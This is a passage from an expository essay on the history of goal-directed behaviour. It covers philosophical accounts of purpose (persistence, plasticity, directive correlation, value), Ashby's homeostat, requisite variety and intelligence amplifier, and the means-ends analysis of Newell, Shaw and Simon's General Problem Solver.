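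Such a minimal notion of belief makes it less clear why a machine cannot have beliefs. If sitting down is enough to show a belief about the chair, a mechanist may ask why a torpedo's turning toward a noise does not show a belief about where the ship is. Taylor needs a further condition to exclude the torpedo. Moulyn (1951), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, wrote that the exchange had overlooked the psychological side of the problem.

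The missing object is a problem for the 1943 paper's feedback account, which made the goal an outside thing that sends signals. It is less of a problem for feedback in general. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with its own setting, even if the furnace is too weak ever to reach that setting. William Powers built a theory of behavior on this kind of internal comparison in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978). In his view, a purposive system acts to control what it senses. A person feeling around in a drawer can compare each thing they touch with the remembered feel of a matchbox, whether or not the drawer holds one.

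A torpedo in an empty sea is harder to describe because it hears nothing and so has no error to correct. A defender of feedback can say that it is still seeking ships because it would turn toward one that came within range. Israel Scheffler, a philosopher at Harvard, examined this kind of answer to the problem of the missing goal object in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). He also raised a second problem, that several goals may fit the same behavior.

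A cat may crouch at a hole that the mouse has already left. It would pounce if a mouse came out, but it might also pounce on a vole, or go and drink if someone put down a bowl of cream. All of these conditionals are true of the cat at once, so they do not show that it is waiting for a mouse.

Even when the goal object is present, there can be too many candidates for the goal. A torpedo that closes on a ship also closes on the ship's propeller and captain. Changing the conditions will separate some of these candidates. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers that drew acoustic torpedoes away from the hull, which showed that the torpedoes steered toward noise and had no separate way to detect a ship. But it does not follow that noise was the goal, since the engineers who built the torpedoes would have said that the ones drawn to noisemakers had missed.

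Scheffler's second problem also arises with animals. In *Teleology*, Beckner (1967) describes a male moth that flies toward the scent that females secrete. If someone puts the scent on a surface covered with insecticide, the moth flies there and dies. Someone studying its steering would say that it was following the scent, whereas a biologist would probably say that it was looking for a female. Feedback explains the flight equally well under either description, so it cannot settle which one names the moth's goal.

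### Persistence and plasticity

Several philosophers hoped to repair the definition by describing the pattern of goal-directed behavior more exactly. In *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, Simon (1976) lists Richard Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and George Sommerhoff among those who tried to replace the language of purpose with neutral terms. He names Charles Taylor and Larry Wright as notable exceptions.

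Nagel used two marks of goal-directed behavior, *plasticity* and *persistence*. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to internal or external changes that would otherwise keep it from that state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the water in a mammal's blood. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and both change their rates when the concentration moves away from about 90 percent.

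Braithwaite's shorter version was "persistence toward the goal under varying conditions". It looks circular because it uses "goal" to define having a goal, but Beckner thinks this is harmless in practice. An observer guesses at a goal from behavior that seems persistent, then checks the guess by looking for more persistence or for sensitivity to changed conditions. For example, a pilot who watches a rocket follow every evasive turn has no doubt about what it is aimed at. Beckner also drops Tolman's requirement that purposive behavior improve with practice, since any ability an animal learns could in principle have been inborn.

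A river causes more trouble. It keeps going until it reaches the sea, and it finds a way around obstacles, but nobody thinks the sea is its goal. Sommerhoff tried to exclude such cases with what he called directive correlation. Take a device that tracks a moving target. The two variables are the target's position and the direction in which the device points, and the goal is that the device points at the target. Sommerhoff set three conditions:

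1. The variables are independent, so that any position of the target is compatible with any direction of the device.
2. An earlier value of some steering variable helps to cause the present values of both. Here that variable is the target's own earlier position.
3. The values caused in this way are enough to bring about the goal.

The behavior is purposive if the steering variable is also one of the two correlated variables, as it is here. The river does not meet the first condition because the direction of its flow depends on the shape of the land.

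The standard test case is a marble in a bowl. Push it in any direction and it rolls back, so it has plasticity. Push it again on the way and it still settles at the bottom, so it has persistence. In a shallow bowl, the force on a marble at distance x from the bottom is roughly

F = −kx

where k is a positive constant. This has the same form as Hammel's rule for body temperature. A formula that relates correction to deviation therefore cannot separate the marble from the mammal. Sommerhoff's condition of independence can, because the marble's position fixes the force on it.

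Nagel also required the variables to be independent, and Bedau tests six ways of reading or extending that requirement. He finds that each one either counts something without a goal as goal-directed or excludes something that has a goal.

| Proposed condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes if temperature changes the band's length |
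| At least two independent forces restore the state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces also work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, since each responds separately to the blood |
| The deflecting forces are independent of the restoring ones | Most goal-directed systems fail, since in them the two balance |
| The two are independent except where the system itself balances them | The marble passes, since shattering the bowl ends the balance |
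| The link between the two is not simple and direct | A pendulum passes if its length varies with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

Nagel answered critics with the fifth condition, which he explained using Watt's governor. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the balance between speed and spread comes from how the governor and engine are connected and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau replies that the marble's balance likewise depends on an intact bowl.

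Bedau's cases are persuasive against the six conditions, but none of the six describes a feedback loop. His most elaborate pendulum has an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, but no part of it measures how far the bob has swung and adjusts the current to match. Under the 1943 paper's classification, the marble's return would be passive behavior, because the push supplies the energy, and the question of purpose would not arise. Persistence and plasticity are more general than negative feedback because they don't specify a mechanism, which is also why the marble satisfies them.

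### Whether a goal must be good for something

For Bedau, adding the feedback loop would not be enough to give the marble a goal. He concludes that no fact about a system's causal workings determines whether it has a goal, and that the missing element in the marble's behavior is value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anyone.

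He supports this by changing who benefits from the marble's motion while keeping the motion the same. In one example, a creature keeps its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. In another, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases, the marble now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system.

For Bedau, the benefit must be real, and X is good for Y only if Y has its own interests, independent of what anyone else values, and X promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bathtub, even though the whirlpool will vanish without it. Bedau rejects the idea that a system has a goal whenever someone takes an interest in where it ends up, because caring about a marble does not give it a goal, and undiscovered organisms have goals that no one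 cares about.

Bedau's imagined organ does not isolate value as well as his argument requires. Putting the marble into a creature adds a beneficiary, but it also adds a body that presumably uses the marble's position to correct its posture, which is a feedback loop. Bedau answers that complexity alone is not enough, because a complicated solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system without having any goal. But a solar system does not use the state of one of its parts to correct the rest, so the comparison does not rule out feedback as what the marble lacked on its own.

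Beckner's moth is also a problem for Bedau, since flying to the insecticide does it no good. Bedau could say that following the scent is normally good for moths. The moth's goal would then depend on what usually happens to moths, and examining this moth's nervous system would not reveal it.

Value supplies a standard for saying that a system has gone wrong, which a feedback loop lacks. Suppose a damaged sensor makes a thermostat hold a room at 12 degrees when the dial reads 20. It holds 12 degrees persistently and plastically, so judged by its behavior alone, it has the goal of keeping the room at 12 and succeeds. The people in the room would say it is failing to keep them warm. Engineers can explain everything the thermostat does without deciding who is right, so the disagreement is only about what to call its purpose.

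### Agents and fields

Philosophers of biology still argue about these questions. In *Goal attributions in biology*, Okasha asks whether statements that attribute goals to living things are literally true, and if not, whether they are a bias that science should remove or a useful heuristic.

Nahas renews the complaint that feedback leaves out the agent who has the goal. He calls a knife's purpose extrinsic because it comes from someone who made the knife or uses it to cut. He calls an organism's purpose intrinsic because the organism directs its own activity toward growth, survival and reproduction. In both cases, he thinks the goal must originate in an agent. By this standard, a torpedo's purpose belongs to the people who built and fired it.

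The 1943 paper also called the torpedo's purpose intrinsic, but only in the sense that the pursuit is built into it. Nahas uses the word for a purpose that comes from the thing's own activity. A torpedo's purpose can be intrinsic in the first sense without being intrinsic in the second. Nahas observes that the paper compares a torpedo's relation to its target with a cat's relation to a mouse, and does not claim that torpedoes and cats are alike in general. His objection does not refute that comparison, but he disputes whether it is enough to explain purpose in living things.

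The biologist Daniel McShea defends a more behavioral view, which does not require an agent. In *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012), he kept persistence and plasticity as the signs of goal-directedness and argued that they arise because the goal-directed thing moves within something larger, which directs it in a general way without fixing its exact path. He and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock developed the idea in *An Externalist Teleology* (2021), where the larger thing is a field. A bacterium swimming toward food moves through a gradient that surrounds it, so the gradient can still redirect it if it strays. The sound of a ship redirects a torpedo in the same way.

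A marble in a bowl also moves within something larger, the bowl and the Earth's gravity. Once someone has pushed the marble, these fix its path exactly, which may be reason enough not to call its behavior purposive. But the torpedo's path is less fixed only because the torpedo steers itself. With its steering disabled, it could drift through the same sound and never turn toward the ship. To exclude the marble, then, McShea and Babcock need to refer to something inside the torpedo, and a feedback mechanism is the obvious candidate.

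## Ashby's homeostat and intelligence as appropriate selection

Feedback keeps a torpedo on course for a ship only if someone has connected its steering correctly. If the connection were reversed, every correction would turn the torpedo further from the ship, and the torpedo could not fix the fault itself. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, wanted to know how animals get such connections right when they do not inherit them.

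Ashby's (1952) standard case in *Design for a Brain* is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. At first it may walk almost into the fire, spit at it or dab at it with a paw, but later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. A student learning to use a microscope has a similar problem, because centering an object on the right of the view requires pushing the slide further to the right. The student's movements are clumsy at first but become coordinated after a few days. Ashby asked what sort of mechanism could change its own connections, and why the changes should usually be for the better.

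Ashby defined "better" in terms of stability. An animal survives only while certain essential variables, such as its supply of food and water, stay within limits. Its behavior is adapted if the animal and its surroundings together form a system that keeps these variables within their limits.

### The homeostat

Ashby described his machine, the homeostat, in 1948. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water between two electrodes and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. The unit then puts out a current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. This current acts on the magnets of the other three units and also on the unit's own. If x₁ to x₄ are the four deviations, the force turning the first magnet is roughly

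F₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

and the other three magnets obey similar equations. The size of each number a depends on how much of the current reaches the magnet, and its sign on the direction in which the current flows. The sixteen numbers together make up the machine's wiring.

With some wirings, all four magnets move to the center and return there after a push, but with others they swing outward faster and faster. A single unit acting on itself shows why. Its equation is F = ax, so the magnet returns to the center if a is negative and accelerates away from it if a is positive.

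So far this is ordinary feedback, which works or fails according to how someone has set it. Ashby then gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position put different values into the wiring. He took the values from a published table of random numbers. The machine works as follows:

1. While all four magnets stay near the center, the switches do not move.
2. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the center, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position, which changes the wiring.
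3. If the magnet is still too far out two or three seconds later, the switch moves again.
4. Once a wiring holds all four magnets within bounds, the switches stop and that wiring remains.

Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 wirings. The switches pass through their positions in a fixed order, so the wiring is random only in the sense that Ashby did not choose the values to suit any particular problem. He called this kind of system *ultrastable*.

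In one test, Ashby let a single unit act on itself and then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet moved away from its center until the switch moved one step, to a value that happened to bring the magnet back. After a second reversal, the switch had to move four times before the magnet returned. In another test, with three units running, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fiber so that they moved together. The machine became unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fiber, the machine became unstable once more, because the new wiring suited only the joined magnets. Nobody had thought of the fiber until the machine was complete, so Ashby could not have prepared a wiring for it.

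Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot that keeps a plane level. If someone connects the automatic pilot to the ailerons in reverse, it keeps making every roll worse. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed a certain angle, its switches would start changing its wiring. If the plane survived these trials, the switches would stop at the first wiring that leveled it.

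Whether the homeostat changes its own behavior depends on which variables an observer counts. Someone who watches only the four magnets sees the machine change, apparently spontaneously, from one way of behaving to another, but someone who also watches the four switches sees a machine of eight variables that follows the same laws throughout. Ashby used this to reconcile the view that living things are strictly determined with the view that they can change spontaneously.

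### Why blind search fails

Ashby admitted that the homeostat often fails, but he argued that some of its failures counted in its favor because he wanted to copy the living brain, not improve on it. For example, if the homeostat's movements could release a powerful spring that dragged its magnets away, it would release the spring because it had no warning of the danger. Animals also do badly when danger comes without warning, which is why traps work. The homeostat's switches also depend on correctly placed bounds. As a human parallel, Ashby cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother had several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. These similarities are weak evidence that brains work as the homeostat does, since any mechanism that relies on warnings will fail without them.

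The homeostat has two other faults that cannot be excused in the same way. It cannot partly succeed, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. It also has no memory of earlier solutions. If it adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it has to start again. A child, by contrast, still remembers two times two after learning two times three.

Ashby reduced the second fault by reversing one of the connections by hand from time to time, so that the machine faced two environments in turn. A wiring that suited only one of them lasted until the next reversal, but the first wiring that suited both stayed permanently.

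This method soon takes too long. Suppose that any wiring has a one in ten chance of being stable in a given environment, that the chances are independent, and that the machine needs one second on average to find a wiring for one environment. The average time for a wiring that suits N environments is then

t = 10ᴺ/10 seconds.

Finding a single wiring that suits three environments at once takes 100 seconds, but finding one that suits 20 takes about 3.2 billion centuries. Adding switches does not help. Ashby calculated that 35 two-way switches would already provide enough wirings for a person to try ten new ones every second for seventy years. He wrote that if people were like homeostats, waiting for a single wiring to supply everything an adult can do, "we would wait for ever".

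If the machine could keep its partial successes, adapting to each of the 20 environments without disturbing what it had already found, it would need 20 seconds at one second each. This requires some of its parts to be independent of others. Someone learning to drive finds that changing gear sends the car toward the pavement, but after practice, changing gear no longer interferes with steering. Ashby therefore gave up the assumption that every variable always affects every other. If many variables stay constant for much of the time, they temporarily cut the connections between parts, so each part can adapt while the rest keep their wiring.

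This was also his answer to the problem of memory, but it raised another difficulty. When something goes wrong, the machine must change the part that caused the failure and leave the others alone. In a research journal note, now in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, Ashby wrote that a system which accumulates adaptations needs a way to send the disruptive feedback fairly accurately to the right switches. The four-unit homeostat cannot do this, because each switch responds only to its own magnet, even if another unit has driven that magnet out of bounds.

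### Requisite variety

A machine that can change its responses still needs enough of them. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) uses a small table to show how many. A disturbance occurs, the regulator then selects a response, and the table gives the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose only outcome a is acceptable. A regulator that responds to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ always gets a. If its only response is α, it gets a different outcome for each disturbance and has no control. If it has α and β, it can get a for the first two disturbances but not for the third.

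"Variety" is the number of different possibilities. If there are r disturbances and c responses, and no outcome appears twice in the same column, then no regulator can reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. Measured as logarithms, the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses obey

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

This is the *law of requisite variety*, which Ashby summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". For example, a press photographer who photographs 20 subjects at different distances and in different light needs a camera with at least 20 settings for all the negatives to come out alike.

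The law follows from the arithmetic of such tables, so no experiment can overturn it, but it has conditions. If each outcome appears k times in a column, some disturbances have the same effect, so the regulator needs less variety and the lower limit falls by log k. A regulator with enough responses can still fail. It must also receive information about the disturbance and connect each disturbance with the right response. The homeostat's switches solve this kind of problem by trial.

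Ashby matched the terms of his account one by one with those of Sommerhoff's directive correlation and thought the two were equivalent. His book's references also include Wiener's *Cybernetics* and Cannon's *The Wisdom of the Body*, but not the 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology".

### A machine that selects better than its designer

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) applied the idea of selection to intelligence, leaving aside the question of what intelligence really is. People want answers to their problems, and he pointed out that answers are easy to produce. For example, the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, a code of 73 binary digits is enough to encode it. By his calculation, the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimeter of air produce that code more than a hundred thousand times a second.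 A child who doodles the equation is not a mathematician, because the child will just as readily doodle that the sum is 2. With some mathematical training, the child stops producing the wrong versions.

On this view, solving a problem means selecting an acceptable answer from a set of possible ones. For example, a child taking an intelligence test selects the right word from all the words they know. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* suggests that "intellectual power" may be equivalent to "power of appropriate selection".

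Ashby measured selection using the information theory of the mathematician Claude Shannon. Picking one item from N takes log₂N bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each answer halves the possibilities. The 1943 paper provided no way to compare how hard two goals were to reach. By Ashby's measure, a goal that one wiring in ten satisfies takes about 3.3 bits of selection, and a goal that requires the same wiring to work in 20 environments takes about 66.

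Ashby argued that selection can happen in two stages, so a machine can supply more selection than its designer put in. He was answering the common objection that a machine can select only what its designer has made it select and so can do no more than the designer. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection. A secretary who then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit selection. In another example, a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each either up or down, which is 36,500 bits of selection a year. If designing a thermostat to make these corrections takes 1,000 bits, the designer gets back about 36 times as much selection in a year as he put in.

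The machine gets the extra selection from a source other than its designer, just as a crane lifts more than its driver could by drawing on another source of power. The thermostat, for example, responds to the temperature of the water directly, without the designer passing that information on. Ashby conceded that the designer of such a machine should think of it as supplementing human selection rather than truly amplifying it. In *What is an Intelligent Machine?*, he applied the same limit to people and computers, neither of which can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. His reply refutes the claim that a machine can never outdo its designer, but it doesn't show that any particular machine will.

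The proposed amplifier was a homeostat on a larger scale. Its designer sets conditions for an economy, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year, and connects the economy to a selecting machine. The machine keeps randomly changing the economy's arrangements until it receives a signal that the conditions hold. The two systems can come to rest together only if each is at rest, so any permanent state must meet the conditions. Ashby proved this as a theorem, but it applies only if the process reaches a permanent state. It does not cover how long that will take or what happens to the people in the economy meanwhile.

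Ashby spent the second half of the paper on how long the search would take. If an answer has n components and each can take k values, blind search may have to test kⁿ combinations. With a thousand components and a hundred values for each, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. Testing a million every microsecond would still take about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. But if the machine can find the right value of each component separately, it needs at most kn tests, or 100,000, which take a little over a day. The lower limit is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one combination, here about 6,644, which would take less than two hours at one a second.

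Reaching that lower limit requires something that can answer questions about whole groups of possibilities. The homeostat's relays respond only to the wiring in use, so the machine cannot determine whether the first half of the set contains a good wiring. Ashby hoped that real problems would fall closer to the middle case, because many social and economic systems have parts that are independent for much of the time. He had not tested this, and wrote only that the possibility "is still open".

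He also suggested using existing knowledge to narrow the search, and searching in a model instead of the real system. Leverrier and Adams located Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, whereas a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. If the model was accurate, the machine could make its failed trials there instead of in the economy. Conant and Ashby later argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) that the best and simplest regulators have to be models. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, avoided blind trial by using the difference between the present state and the goal to choose its next step.

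Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared Ashby's proposal to the engine of a bulldozer. Ashby's paper appeared in *Automata Studies*. The bibliography in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists Shannon and John McCarthy as the volume's editors. McCarthy therefore very probably knew Ashby's account of intelligence, though that does not show that his own definition came from it.

The plumber example exposes a weakness in the measure, which is that bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, not how hard it is to know which choice is appropriate. A secretary who looks up a name in alphabetical order exerts 15.6 bits of selection with little thought, whereas a doctor who chooses correctly between two treatments may need years of training to exert one bit. The number of bits also depends on the set of alternatives, as Ashby stressed, so a goal has no fixed number of bits until someone has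 listed the other possible outcomes.

### Goals as bounds

Ashby argued that keeping one variable constant often requires great activity in others. This was his answer to the objection that the homeostat seems a poor model of animals that hunt and explore, or of people who prove theorems, because its only goal is to keep its magnets within bounds and it does nothing more once they are there. A searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles to keep the angle between its beam and the aircraft at zero. A driver on a winding lane constantly turns the wheel to stay the same distance from the edge. The target can also change. If a regulator can produce any outcome despite disturbances, whoever sets its target can have a, then b, then a again. The bounds also need not concern survival, as the economic example shows.

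Ashby set the homeostat's bounds himself. He thought that making any regulator was itself an act of regulation, so that one regulator comes from another, and that the series begins with natural selection, which has favored regulators for as long as there has been life. This explains how an animal can have goals that no designer gave it, although the homeostat's goal still depends on its builder.

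Bounds describe some goals poorly. A person who wants as much money as possible has no level at which to stop, so no equilibrium counts as success. Given a very high bound, a machine built like the homeostat would treat every sum below the bound as an equal failure and keep changing its wiring, even while it was getting richer. A. Harry Klopf, whose work helped start reinforcement learning, later rejected equilibrium as the aim of adaptive systems in favor of seeking a maximum.

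## Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

In 1957, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that identified how the present state differed from the goal and then picked an action known to change that kind of difference. The homeostat's relays detected that a magnet had swung too far, but not what was wrong with the wiring, so its switches could only move on to the next wiring in line. GPS's early problems came mostly from symbolic logic, and its goals were descriptions stored in a computer's memory.

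### A factory and a theorem prover

Herbert Simon already knew the engineering theory of feedback. In *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control* (1952), he treated the rate at which a factory makes a single product as the output of a control system, and he constructed a cost measure for comparing decision rules. He used Laplace transforms, which turn equations about change over time into algebra, to study whether such a system is stable and where it settles. A manager who orders more goods whenever stocks run low can overshoot just as a badly adjusted thermostat does, especially if the goods take weeks to arrive.

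Newell worked at RAND, a research corporation in Santa Monica, and Simon was a consultant there. *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom's (1992) survey of Newell's research, mentions that a colleague at RAND was building mechanical turtles that rolled about and looked for power outlets when their batteries ran low. But it traces the method of GPS to recordings of students solving problems, not to turtles or servomechanisms. Simon's paper shows that he knew the mathematics of feedback before GPS existed, but this is not evidence that GPS came from it.

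The direct ancestor of GPS was the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It worked backward from the theorem. For example, if it had to prove "p implies p" and already had the theorem "p implies (p or p)", it only needed to prove "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom. When the program could not solve the new problem immediately, it added the problem to a list of subproblems and tried the same methods on it.

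Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, report that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, about half of them in less than a minute each. The best exhaustive method they could devise would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in minutes. The program's success depended heavily on what it had proved before. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, but failed with only the axioms. When the experimenters gave it one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes.

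Newell and colleagues thought that the computer had given words like "purpose" and "insight" an operational meaning that no one need object to. They suspected that opposition to vitalism had partly led behaviorists to picture the brain as a passive switchboard. A computer is plainly a mechanism, yet its response to an input depends on elaborate programs already stored in it. This defense of purpose differs from the one in the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, which left out the machine's internal workings.

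### Objects, operators and differences

Newell, Shaw and Simon presented GPS at a conference in Paris in June 1959. Their paper, *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, appeared the following month in Computers and Automation (1959). Newell and Simon's earlier account, *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), is dated 30 December 1958.

GPS represents every problem as a set of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are expressions and the operators are rules for rewriting them. A difference is any feature on which two objects do not match.

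The Paris paper introduces means-ends analysis with the example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and wants is one of distance, which a car can change. The car needs a new battery to start, and a repair shop has batteries, but the shop does not know that the parent needs one. This is a difference of communication, which a telephone can remove. At each step, the parent identifies a difference and looks for something that changes it. If that thing is not available, getting it becomes the next goal.

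To use means-ends analysis, a program must hold several goals at once and keep track of which one serves which. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes how one version of GPS did this. Each goal was a structure of about 100 to 150 computer words in memory. It belonged to one of a few types, had a place in a network of goals above and below it, and kept a record of the program's attempts to achieve it. The program worked on one goal at a time and, depending on the result, went back up to the goal that this one served or down to a new subgoal.

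Like a goal in GPS, a thermostat's setting is physically present in the machine, but it is a single value used in a single comparison. GPS could read a goal, break it into parts, compare it with other goals and reject it. Goals also took up a lot of memory. GPS-2-2 had about 16,000 words of working space, enough for no more than 160 goals even if it stored nothing else there, though it could move some goals to auxiliary storage.

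### Three types of goal

GPS has three basic types of goal, and a method for each.

- **Transform object a into object b.** The program compares a with b and finds the most important difference. It sets up the goal of reducing that difference, which produces a new object c if it succeeds. It then sets up the goal of transforming c into b.
- **Reduce a difference between a and b.** The program looks up an operator that affects this kind of difference and sets up the goal of applying it to a. If that fails, it looks for another operator.
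- **Apply an operator to a.** The program checks whether a has the form that the operator requires. If so, it produces the result. If not, it sets up the goal of transforming a into the required form.

The methods call one another in a circle, since transforming leads to reducing, reducing to applying, and applying back to transforming. Newell, Shaw and Simon call the underlying idea subgoal reduction, or replacing one goal with a set of easier ones. They warn that it is less obvious than it looks, because none of the chess and checkers programs of the time made essential use of it.

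The second method requires information about which operators affect which differences. For logic problems, GPS used a *table of connections*, with a row for each difference and a column for each of twelve rules. It also used a list that ranked the differences from most to least important. The examples below are simplified, and the last column gives one rule that can help with each difference.

| Rank | Difference | Present object | Wanted object | A relevant rule |
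|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A variable is missing | P | P or Q | From A, derive "A or X" |
| 2 | There is an extra variable | P and R | R | From "A and B", derive B |
| 3 | A variable occurs too few times | P | P or P | A becomes "A or A" |
| 4 | A variable occurs too many times | P or P | P | "A or A" becomes A |
| 5 | The sign is wrong | Q | not Q | "If A then B" becomes "if not B then not A" |
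| 6 | The connective is wrong | if P then Q | P or Q | "If A then B" becomes "not A or B" |
| 7 | The grouping is wrong | P or (Q or R) | (P or Q) or R | Move the parentheses |
| 8 | The order is wrong | P or Q | Q or P | Swap the two sides |

A difference between two whole expressions outranks any difference between their parts. The ranking reflects how hard the differences are to remove. GPS may create an easy difference in order to remove a hard one, but not the reverse, so repeated exchanges should gradually leave only easy differences.

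Before GPS works on a goal, it evaluates whether the goal is worth achieving and likely to be achieved. One test rejects a subgoal if the difference it addresses is no easier to reduce than the difference that led to the subgoal.

### Sixteen goals in a logic problem

The Paris paper gives a short example in which GPS must turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The program passes through four expressions.

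| Expression | How GPS obtains it |
|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | Given |
| (if not P then Q) and R | Swap the two sides |
| (P or Q) and R | Rewrite "if" as "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | Swap P and Q |

Goal 1 is to transform the first expression into the last. GPS compares them and finds R on the left where it should be on the right. One expression also has an "if" where the other has an "or", and a wrong connective normally takes priority over a wrong order. But the "if" is inside a part of the expression, so GPS deals with the order of the whole first. Goal 2 is to reduce the difference in order. The table of connections gives the rule for swapping two sides, so Goal 3 is to apply it. Goal 4 is to check that the expression has the required form. It does, so GPS applies the rule and produces the second expression.

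Goal 5 is to transform this new expression into the desired one. The most important remaining difference is the "if" on the left, and Goal 6 is to reduce it. The first rule GPS finds in the table rewrites "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)". Goal 7 is to apply this rule to the left part, and Goal 8 is to put that part in the form the rule requires. That form has an "or", but the left part has an "if", so Goal 9 is to change the "if" to an "or".

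That is the same change as in Goal 6, and GPS rejects Goal 9 because its difference is no easier. Without the test, the program would look up the same rule in the table again, reach the same requirement for an "or", and repeat these steps until it ran out of memory.

GPS goes back to Goal 6 and takes the next rule, which turns "if A then B" into "not A or B". Goal 10 is to apply this rule, and in Goal 11 GPS confirms that it fits, with "not P" in place of A. The two negations of P cancel, leaving "(P or Q) and R". In Goal 12, GPS compares this with the target expression and finds that only the order of P and Q is wrong. Goals 13, 14 and 15 repeat the steps of Goals 2, 3 and 4 on the left part alone. In Goal 16, GPS finds that the result is identical to the target expression and ends the search. GPS stops at the first derivation that works and does not look for a shorter one.

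The example contains only one wrong turn. Newell, Shaw and Simon admit that, for lack of space, they chose examples that stay close to the correct path and so understate the trial and error involved. Newell's guide uses the same problem to explain GPS-2-2. Before that program began working on the problem, the computer had already used 35,592 cycles of its programming language on preparation, including converting goals, rules and expressions into internal form.

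GPS used the same three methods to prove the trigonometric identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, which took 33 goals. Four of these were attempts to combine terms, and they changed nothing. A student would learn to start by reducing everything to sines and cosines. GPS more or less did this, but only because it treated each tangent or cotangent as an extra variable to remove.

### Planning by leaving out details

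Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore added a planning method, in which GPS first solves a simplified version of the problem. In logic, the simplified version leaves out the connectives, the signs and the order of the variables, and keeps only the information about which variables occur together.

One example problem is to turn "(if R then not P) and (if not R then Q)" into "not (not Q and P)". Without the details, this means getting from (PR)(QR) to (PQ). One three-step solution is to separate out (PR), separate out (QR), and join the two through R, which they share. GPS translates these steps back into the full rules and tries to carry them out. The first two work immediately. For the third, GPS must turn "if not R then Q" into "if not Q then R" before it can join this to "if R then not P". The result is "if not Q then not P", which GPS turns into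 the target expression in two more steps. The whole solution takes 25 goals.

GPS tried this plan second. Its first plan also solved the simplified problem, but GPS could not carry it out with the details restored. The method loses time on such plans, though Newell, Shaw and Simon thought it usually saved far more. As in Ashby's calculations for his intelligence amplifier, several short searches take far fewer trials than one long one. But Ashby relied on the problem having independent parts, whereas GPS looks for a way to divide it.

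### Comparison with students thinking aloud

GPS was also a theory of how people think. Newell and Simon asked college sophomores to think aloud while solving logic problems, and compared the transcripts, which they called protocols, with the steps of their programs. Most behaviorists distrusted the protocols as introspection. But a student who says "now I need to get rid of this R" is not offering a theory of the mind, and Newell and colleagues answered that thinking aloud is behavior, just as circling an answer on a test is.

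According to Laird and Rosenbloom, the protocols suggested that students were more goal-directed than the Logic Theorist and chose each rule by how well it would bring the current expression closer to the goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon designed GPS to work this way, so its resemblance to the students is partly a result of its design. A fairer test would be to use GPS to predict the steps of students whose protocols had not influenced the program.

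Even a close match with one student would show only that the processes in GPS are sufficient to produce that student's steps. The student might have used other processes, and another student might take different steps. In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon argued that sufficiency was strong evidence when no rival theory could explain how anyone solved such problems. The argument was reasonable then, but it became weaker as soon as someone wrote a different program that solved the same problems.

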